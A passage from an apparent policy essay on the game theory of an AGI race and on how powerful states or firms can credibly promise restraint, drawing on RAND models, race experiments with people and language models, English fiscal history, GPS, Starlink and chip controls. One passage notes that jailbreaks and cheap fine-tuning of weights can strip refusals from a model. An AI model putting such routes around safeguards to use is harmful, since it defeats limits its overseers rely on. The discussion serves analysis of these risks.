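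| | c = 10: rival at baseline | c = 10: rival accelerates | c = 30: rival at baseline | c = 30: rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60 | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| **Accelerated** | 74 | 50 | 54 | 30 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both went slow. When c is 30, they are in a stag hunt. Accelerating against a slow rival yields only 54, so each country does better by going slow if the other does too.

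Even when c is above 24, a country should keep to the baseline only if its confidence that the rival will do the same is above 24 ÷ c. That is 80% when c is 30, and 50% when c is 48. Greater danger therefore lowers the confidence needed for restraint, but two countries that distrust each other could still race towards a risk that both consider very serious.

The condition also suggests ways to change the game without changing the danger. If the winner promised to share enough of AGI's benefits to raise B from 20 to 70, the left side would fall to 9, and the dilemma at c = 10 would become a stag hunt. Each country would still need to believe the winner's promise and be 90% sure that the other would show restraint.

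Abraham and colleagues point out that their model subtracts the same c whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that c is 10 when one country accelerates and 40 when both do. Accelerating would still be the better choice against a slow rival, but against a fast one a country would gain 24 and lose 30 by accelerating. Each country would then want to accelerate only if the other did not. The model also treats AGI as certain to arrive, so the baseline is a slower race and neither country can choose to stop.

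In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models competition between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes existential risks that accumulate over time, which fits the role of c in the earlier model.

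### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Many people who oppose a pause assume the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable, because a country that broke out of it could win a decisive advantage. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not apply to AGI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but in Ash's view building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

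*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay from August 2026, disputes this with a model much like RAND's. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Whoever builds first may lose control of the system, and then both sides suffer doom.

Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and a joint pause is worth 0. If the chance of doom is 5%, a side that builds alone expects 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, so it prefers building to a joint pause. If the chance is 20%, it expects 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so it would rather pause if the other side does. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 10%, or at 1% if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good. Ash's 50% threshold is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

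The fear of losing to China or another rival doesn't change this threshold, because it compares a joint pause with building alone, and a side doesn't lose the race in either case. But the fear does raise the amount of trust a pause requires. At a 20% chance of doom, each side should pause if it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, it would need to be 62% sure. The philosophy teacher who wrote the essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, so Aschenbrenner's worry about a secret breakout is still serious in a stag hunt.

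The essay's argument is closer to that of Abraham and colleagues at RAND than the titles suggest. In both models, a side does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. If it expects its rival to hold back, it weighs the advantage of speed against the danger it would add. RAND's model leaves the size of that danger open and allows for either game. The essay assumes the danger is large and cites AI company leaders' estimates of the risk, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put at 10% or more.

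Those estimates support the essay's conclusion only if the leaders also think doom is much worse than winning is good. One reader objected that building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, the kind of gain Bostrom's calculations include. A leader who valued that as highly as avoiding doom would be in a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 50%. The essay also assumes that neither side loses anything in a joint pause. If each side lost 0.5 in benefits by pausing, the threshold in the example would rise from 10% to 15%.

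A joint pause also requires both sides to see the danger. Suppose one country puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and its rival puts it at 2%. The optimistic country races whatever the other does. The pessimistic country would prefer a joint pause, but if its rival is racing, its best response is to race too. Both countries therefore race, even if the pessimistic one is right about the risk.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find conditions under which a state should pause even if its rival races. Each of two states chooses to pause, with no risk of disaster, or to race, with a 15% risk. They take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The harm from a disaster, C, is measured relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. Unlike the RAND model and the essay, this model lets one state start with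 a lead and win even if it pauses.

Four outcomes are possible, depending on C and the size of the lead:

| Outcome | What the states do in equilibrium | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | A disaster would be so costly that racing offers no real gain |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | The leader is likely to win anyway, and the other state has a small chance of overtaking it |
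| Preemption | Both race | The states are close together and fear losing more than disaster |

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the games within Preemption.

An example with invented odds shows why a lead matters. Suppose that losing is worth 0, and that the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both states make the same choice and a 90% chance if it alone pauses. If C is 5 and the other state races, the leader's expected payoff is about 0.83 from pausing and 0.06 from racing, because racing adds only five points to its chance of winning but brings a 15% risk of disaster. If the leader pauses, the other state expects 0.05 from pausing and 0.01 from racing, so both pause without a treaty. If C is only 1, the other state expects 0.07 from racing, so it races while the leader still pauses.

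The same reasoning fails when the two states are equally strong. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, and a state that pauses alone has a 20% chance. If C is 5, each state should pause only if it trusts the other to pause. If C is 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The claim that self-interest can favour a moratorium without trust therefore holds only if the leader loses little by pausing. A state with a long lead might lose only five points from a short pause. But the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Roussel and colleagues cite as the call for a moratorium, proposes a ban on development until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Few states would keep their lead through a pause with no fixed end if the rival kept going.

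Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, government actions and opinion polls. This evidence is indirect, because the model depends on the perceptions of the people who decide for each state. Stated concern also doesn't always lead to restraint, since several executives who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI went on building it. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban. This may have influenced the choice of evidence about perceptions, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

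### Race experiments with people and language models

All these models assume that players choose the best reply to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company in a technology race against one other participant. Unlike the one-off choices above, the race had many rounds, and players could see their rival's earlier moves.

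In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival was safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival was unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

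But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

On average, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later. In the 90% group, a winner who played unsafe at the average rate had about a 50% chance of losing everything. The results supported neither of the predictions the researchers made before collecting the data: that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who took more risks in a separate gambling task would behave differently in the race.

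They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The clearest was a response to the rival. When a player had just chosen safe development and the gap in the race was average, the player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80% higher if the rival had just done so.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just chosen safe development, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to continue. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and warn against reading the associations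 as causal. Unsafe choices also move a player ahead, so the effect of position is hard to separate from a player's general habits.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models. Their team included both researchers from the human experiment. They had each model play the race 60 times and compared the first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

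| Players | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it responded to different things. A rival's last move best predicted what people did next, but it poorly predicted what GPT-5.4-nano did.

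The results do not generally support the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84% and 87%. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to act as an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Adding competitors had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

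Pham and colleagues also checked whether a language model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside the group of seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers showed it the consequences of each move. A language model's choices in such a game may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt or mistakes in arithmetic rather than a judgement about risk.

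Equilibrium theory predicted the human results poorly. A model in which more profitable strategies spread through a population predicts unsafe choices about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's choices barely changed across this range. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the general pattern only by adding a lot of random behaviour to the model. A regulator who relied on the theory might expect a larger penalty to stop unsafe development almost completely, even though real players would hardly react.

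A laboratory game can show whether people tend to copy a rival's risky move when they face payoffs like these. It is much less informative about how often companies will take risks, because the experimenters choose the rewards and penalties. Every player in this experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas in the models of AGI a disaster hurts everyone.

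Companies also have boards, regulators and reputations to consider, and far more than £2 at stake. Their records would be better evidence. For example, if developers regularly shortened their safety tests after a rival announced a new model, that would suggest that rivals make them less careful.

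## Promises that lose their force as power grows

Two rivals who would both prefer a joint pause still need a reason to trust each other. Each could promise restraint, but by the time they have to keep that promise, breaking it may be far more attractive. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of countries that agree to share supplies and then face great pressure to break the agreement in a crisis such as a pandemic.

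The simplest version of the problem is a two-step game. First, a holder promises restraint and another party decides whether to rely on the promise. Then the holder keeps the promise or breaks it. The holder keeps it only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it, counting penalties, lost reputation and its own dislike of breaking its word. The other party can work this out in advance, so it relies on the promise only if it expects those losses to be large enough at the second step. A promise is a credible commitment if keeping it will still be in the holder's interest at that point, or if breaking it will be impossible.

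Suppose the holder of a critical switch would always lose 10 by breaking a promise, while its gain from doing so starts at 2 and doubles every year, as it might for a country whose AI is improving quickly. The gain is 4 after one year, 8 after two and 16 after three, passing 10 about four months into the third year. From then on, the holder does better by breaking the promise, even if it made the promise sincerely.

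Doubling the penalty to 20 delays this by just one year, and raising it tenfold to 100 delays it by about three years and four months. The promise would last only if the penalty grew as fast as the gain.

### Binding oneself

A holder who wants others to believe a promise can set up a penalty for breaking it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

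The bet works because the buyer would forfeit more than the $4,000 he could gain by breaking his word. If he found a job next door and the house became worth $30,000 to him, he would pay up to $25,000 for it and lose the bet.

The seller also has to know about the bet and must not be able to undo it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel. A holder who wants to bind itself therefore needs a penalty that nobody can easily waive.

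A government can face this problem even if it has no selfish aims. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where society would be better off without houses. Suppose that living there is worth 30 more to the residents than living elsewhere, that floods would do 80 in damage, and that levees to prevent it cost 50. The government announces that it will not build levees. If people believed this, they would stay away, because the damage would exceed their gain of 30. But once the houses are there, the government does best by spending 50 to prevent 80 in damage. People foresee this and build, so society spends 50 on levees for a gain of 30 and ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had moved in.

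Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government considers the whole future every time it decides, so the problem isn't short-sightedness. But when it decides about levees, the houses already exist, so it ignores the effect that people's expectations about levees had on their decision to build.

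Patents raise the same problem. Inventors invest because the government promises them a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. The problem could also affect Bostrom's plan to pause once superintelligence is ready, and safety policies in which companies promise to stop at a certain level of danger.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to follow a rule instead of making a new decision each time. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem there, as long as the government didn't repeal it under pressure from people who wanted to build.

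### Why it is hard to buy out the powerful

If a holder's power does more harm than good, the people it harms might offer to buy it. Suppose a ruler's power is worth 100 to him and costs his subjects 300. They could pay him 200 to give it up, and each side would be 100 better off. The political Coase theorem, which extends an idea of the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people would always strike such bargains if negotiating cost nothing.

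Daron Acemoglu's 2003 paper *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* explains why these bargains fail. If the ruler gives up power first, his subjects control the state and have no reason to pay him. If they pay first, he can keep both the money and the power. Two companies could rely on a court to enforce their contract, but no court can enforce one against whoever controls the state. A harmful distribution of power can therefore last even when everyone can see a better one.

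*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves. This was true even when some players had more of these options than others, and when using them required redistributing political power.

Sharing the benefits of AGI could turn RAND's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the proposal has the same weakness as the ruler's bargain. A country that slows down gives up its chance of winning before the winner has to share anything. When the time comes to share, the winner may have little to fear from refusing.

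### The English Crown after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) makes the best-known claim that a powerful holder solved this problem. In the early seventeenth century, English kings often needed loans and often broke the terms. In 1617, for example, James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, which the lenders did not recover until 1628.

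A king who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay, just as repetition can sustain restraint in the prisoner's dilemma. North and Weingast argue that war weakened this reason, because a king who might lose his throne cared much more about money now than about being able to borrow in ten years. He was therefore most likely to default when he was borrowing most.

In the revolution of 1688–89, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. North and Weingast argue that the Crown could no longer change a loan's terms without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to protect. The king also lost the power to dismiss judges at will. From 1694 he borrowed through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop paying out if he stopped paying interest. Parliament had removed two kings within living memory, so its threat to remove another was believable.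 In return, Parliament gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders now believed the government's promises. They also explain why Parliament didn't abuse its power as the king had. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts protected private property from both.

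Historians and economists have disputed almost every part of this account. Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point, but they think it mattered for the economy because it brought in party ministries dominated by Whigs, who had a programme of economic modernisation. They find few new rules in the settlement. Its Declaration of Rights said only that Parliaments ought to meet frequently, and a medieval statute had already called for one every year. Parliament had abolished the king's special courts in 1641 and set up bodies to examine public accounts in 1644 and 1667. Yet from 1689 Parliament did meet every year, which suggests to Pincus and Robinson that it had become better able to enforce the old rules.

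Other critics deny that the government became more trustworthy. Gregory Clark and Robert Allen note that interest rates did not fall immediately after 1688, though one would expect them to if lenders felt safer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the government was trying to borrow far more than before, which tends to push rates up. The growth of the debt is also imperfect evidence for North and Weingast, since William needed to borrow much more to fight the war, although lenders still had to be willing to supply the money.

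Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, identifies a different constraint, Parliament's use of short revenue grants. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life, but it granted William the customs duties for successive terms of six months, six months, one year, four years and five years. Cox calculates that the revenue Parliament could threaten to cut off, discounted for the time before each grant ran out, was worth about 7% of James's annual income but 69% of William and Mary's. Tax revenue also grew, reaching three times its 1665–1685 average by 1700. Parliament could be generous because short grants meant it didn't have to trust the king for long.

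If Cox is right, the Crown kept its promises partly because war, which made default more tempting, also made William more dependent on taxes that only Parliament could renew. A country with overwhelmingly powerful AI might instead depend less on the people it had made promises to as its gains from breaking those promises grew.

### An American promise not to use AI against other states

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". They suppose that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on every important matter indefinitely. They are not sure that this is possible. But a rival that feared such an advantage might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, so a believable promise would protect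 Americans too.

Patell and Guest's model extends the two-step game. The United States makes its promise, and its rival then either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States obtains the advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival. An aggressive government would gain from doing so but would face a penalty for breaking its promise, while a restrained government would have nothing to gain. They show that the promise works if the penalty is at least as large as the aggressive government's gain. Both kinds of government would then keep the promise, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces.

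It is hard to find a penalty that would still deter the United States from breaking its promises once it has the advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A sum of money that seems enormous today could be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger. Concern for reputation may not deter a president either, because American voters might not punish one for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because a country might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt it would be enough.

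The government's aims may change as well as its power, which is the type-shift problem. A restrained president may leave office, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the rival would lose 5 by attacking first and 100 by being trampled. If the penalty would not stop an aggressive government, the rival should wait only when it puts the chance of a restrained government turning aggressive at 5% or less. A country that elects a president every four years would find it hard to offer that assurance. A penalty large enough to stop even an aggressive government would make a change of president matter much less.

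### Which costly signals work

Because statements are easy to make, states often try to show their intentions through costly actions. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the state pays | What it pays if it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Nothing | A public pledge that would embarrass leaders who broke it |
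| Sunk costs | Now | The full cost | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | Later | The full cost | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | Nothing in the end, because it gets the money back | A deposit that the state would forfeit |

Sunk costs can make a threat credible. A government that cares little about a dispute is unlikely to spend money mobilising its army, so one that does shows that it may be willing to fight. Sunk costs fail to make a promise of restraint credible because an insincere government gains more from being believed. Suppose that the United States would lose 20 in a war, and that an aggressive government would gain 50 by overriding its rival's interests. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would spend up to 70, because it would avoid the war and later collect the 50 as well.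 An aggressive government would therefore spend any amount that a restrained one would. If the United States spent 30, its rival would even have reason to suspect that it was aggressive, because a restrained government would not spend more than 20.

The spending also doesn't affect the later decision, because the money is gone whether or not the United States keeps its word. Instalment costs have the same defect. Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they make breaking the promise worse for the United States than keeping it.

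Patell and Guest suggest several modest ways for the United States to constrain itself in the near future. It could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty and write that principle into its model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. It could also require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, so that a president who ignored Congress would suffer more political damage.

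Such a law would need careful drafting. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that Congress never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. A strike by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Some measures could also backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced special rules for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that it was close to having them.

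### Putting assets in escrow

Escrow could impose a larger reducible cost. An independent third party would hold assets that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. The deposit could in principle be as large as necessary, but it would have to keep doubling if the gain from breaking the promise kept doubling. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

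The third party also has to decide when to give the assets back. If it returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. Using computer chips as the deposit could avoid this problem, because the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet without ever needing them back. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Another option is to return the deposit some years after American AI reaches an agreed level, which would at least give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

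A country able to overpower its rival might also be able to take back its deposited chips by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, so that the United States would have to strike both targets at once. But the United States could also apply the kind of pressure Schelling described, by threatening the host or offering it a reward for leaving the chips alone. After a successful attack, the host might gain nothing by destroying them.

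An automatic penalty would take the decision away from the host. Patell and Guest imagine a device that cuts power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike. But rivals would have a reason to fake evidence of a strike, and a false alarm could leave the country defenceless. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

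### Removing the option

A holder can remove its own ability to break a promise, rather than attach a penalty to breaking it. The US government did this with the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite navigation network that its military runs and people worldwide use. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver could be wrong by as much as 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice that month, but the satellites could still degrade the signal, so any later president could have ordered it resumed.

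In 2007 the US government announced that it would buy the next generation of GPS satellites, GPS III, without the function that degrades the signal. Once these satellites have replaced the older ones, a president who wanted to degrade the signal in the same way would need new satellites, which take years to build and launch. The change therefore protects users both if a president has a change of mind and if a later president has different aims.

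The United States gave up only one of its powers over GPS. It still runs the satellites, and its military can jam the signal in a particular region. The promise required little sacrifice because regional jamming let the military deny the signal to an enemy without degrading it for everyone. Europe later built its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on American decisions.

Patell and Guest call a measure that removes the option a "foreclosure guarantee". For AI, the United States could try to build systems that lack the capabilities needed to trample a rival, or that have them but refuse to use them even when the government asks. Either would be much harder than leaving one function out of a satellite. The ability to design weapons probably comes with general scientific ability, so removing it could also remove much of the system's usefulness. Even an AI that never worked on weapons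 might invent something for medicine or industry that the military could use.

Jailbreaks make refusals unreliable, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train many refusals away. A model that reliably refused might still help build a successor that did not. Developers could try to make each generation pass its limits on to the next, but if nobody could remove those limits, mistakes in them would be hard to correct.

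The United States would then have to prove what it had done. Anyone with a receiver could tell if the United States started degrading the GPS signal again, whereas a government could use an AI system to plan an attack without any outward sign. A rival would need to know that every powerful American system it had heard of was limited as promised, that nobody had removed the limits since the last check, and that there were no secret systems. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. The United States would want to hide many of the details that inspectors needed, because those details could help rivals build better AI. Locks built into chips might eventually help, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most flexible kind could take several years to develop.

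Narrower limits are easier to build and to check. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its own location. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to detect whether one has happened, and both its owner and its enemies have reasons to feed it false signals. But such limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the weapons that could threaten it. A country with a thousand limited missiles and a few hundred ordinary ones could still attack with the ordinary ones.

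### How much reassurance is enough

A promise that falls short of a guarantee might still prevent a war. Patell and Guest's hardest case assumes that the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. A real government would probably be unsure about both. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to trample other countries. The overall chance is 10%, above the 5% limit in the earlier example, so the rival attacks. Measures that brought the last figure below 20% would make it wait, even if it did not fully trust the American promise.

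The promise may not have to last forever. If the rival expects to catch up within two years, and over that time the gain from breaking the promise rises from 2 to 8 while the loss from breaking it stays at 10, the promise would last long enough. But the United States would have to guess at all these figures, and a rival considering an attack would have little reason to reveal them. Patell and Guest warn that the United States might not find out whether others believed its promise until it was too late to strengthen it.

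## Power over those who depend on the switch

A holder that doesn't want to attack anyone may still gain by breaking a promise of restraint. If other people rely on its technology, it can threaten to cut them off unless they give it something it wants. How much it can get depends on what they would lose by leaving.

Suppose a holder's AI system is worth 100 a year to a customer, and the best alternative is worth 40. The customer would give up to 60 a year to keep its access, because anything more would leave it worse off than switching. The holder can ask for money or for a concession worth as much to the customer, such as a change of policy. A customer with an alternative worth 95 would give up at most 5, and one with no alternative might give up almost all 100.

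The customer also has to believe the threat. A holder that cuts off a customer loses that customer's fees, so the threat is more believable if those fees are small, if other customers are watching, or if the holder would gain from the cut-off itself.

### How threats wear out

Each threat gives customers a reason to build alternatives. Suppose the holder has been charging 15 a year. The customer can raise the value of its alternative by 20 each year, at a cost of 60 each time, until it matches the holder's system. At a fee of 15 this isn't worthwhile, because the customer would spend 180 to save 15 a year and need 12 years to recover the money.

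The holder then starts demanding as much as it can. Each improvement now cuts that amount by 20 a year and pays for itself in three years, so the customer starts building.

| Year | Value of the alternative | Most the holder can demand | Holder's total from the highest demands | Holder's total from a fee of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 45 |
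| 4 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 150 |

The holder collects 120 and then nothing. The customer loses 300, because it also spends 180 on a replacement for something that already worked.

Whether the holder does better by making the demands depends on how long it expects people to need its system. If that need has a 90% chance of lasting another year, each year, the steady fee is worth 150 and the demands about 112. At 80%, the fee is worth 75 and the demands about 105. The two are equal at about 86%. A developer that expects a competitor to overtake it soon, or a president near the end of a term, therefore has more reason to use its leverage now.

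A patient holder would prefer the steady fee, but it has to convince the customer that it will keep the fee steady. A customer that expects a demand for 60 next year will start building now.

### States that control network hubs

Some users can't build an alternative by themselves. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub everyone else uses. Banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, because other banks use it. A bank that left for an empty rival network would have nobody to send instructions to. Leaving makes sense only if enough other banks leave too, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

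Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a hub. It can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena. The state can also deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union prohibited it from serving them and members of the US Congress threatened it with sanctions. Few states can do either, because both require legal authority over the hub and agencies able to use it.

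One objection is that cutting off a country often fails to change its behaviour. Several large Russian banks lost access to SWIFT in March 2022, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, but it was also under an oil embargo, so it is hard to say how much losing access to SWIFT contributed. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that a country resists more when it expects further conflicts with the state making the threat, since giving in now would weaken it later. Allies have less reason to fear this, so a state may get more from threatening them than from threatening its enemies.

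Critics also doubt that hubs last. Russia and China have both built their own payment messaging systems. Farrell and Newman accept that overusing a hub can drive others away, so the dispute is mostly about how quickly that happens. The Russian and Chinese systems still have far less reach than SWIFT, which suggests that leaving a hub is slow when users have to switch together.

Their account also concentrates on states, although a company usually runs the hub and may have aims of its own.

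### Starlink over Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, since the Russian invasion of 2022. Its best alternative, the European operator Eutelsat, had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine in April 2025, while Starlink had about 50,000.

In September 2022, Elon Musk ordered SpaceX to switch off Starlink coverage near Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, according to three people cited in a July 2025 Reuters investigation. Brovko's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off* reports that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted drones and artillery and upset a plan to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav. Musk reportedly feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons (Euromaidan Press, *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*). SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate (Particle.news, *New Reports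 Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*).

Musk has acknowledged a different decision from the same month, when he refused to turn on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. He said in 2023 that SpaceX had not cut anything off because the service had never been active there, but the refusal still left Ukraine's forces without a connection.

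Neither decision was an attempt to extract a concession. The clearest report of such an attempt came in February 2025, when Reuters wrote that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for access to its minerals. Musk denied the report.

On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian troops found that SpaceX had restricted their Starlink terminals, slowing the drones that used them, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Relations between President Trump and President Zelensky were in crisis at the time. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the order came from the White House, and one senior official said it did not come from Trump, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Trump said the limits were gone, but Ukrainian defence officials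 contradicted him, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026).

Ukraine's satellite links returned to full speed on October 24. Zoria (2026) reports in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* that Musk, who had earlier said the US government decides such limits, now wrote that "we simply enforced our terms" to close a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes. For ten days, Ukraine could not be sure who was restricting its terminals or what would get the limits lifted.

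Ukraine's defence ministry had already asked for American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China each control something the other needs. American companies design the most powerful AI chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines.

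The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. That month, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week.

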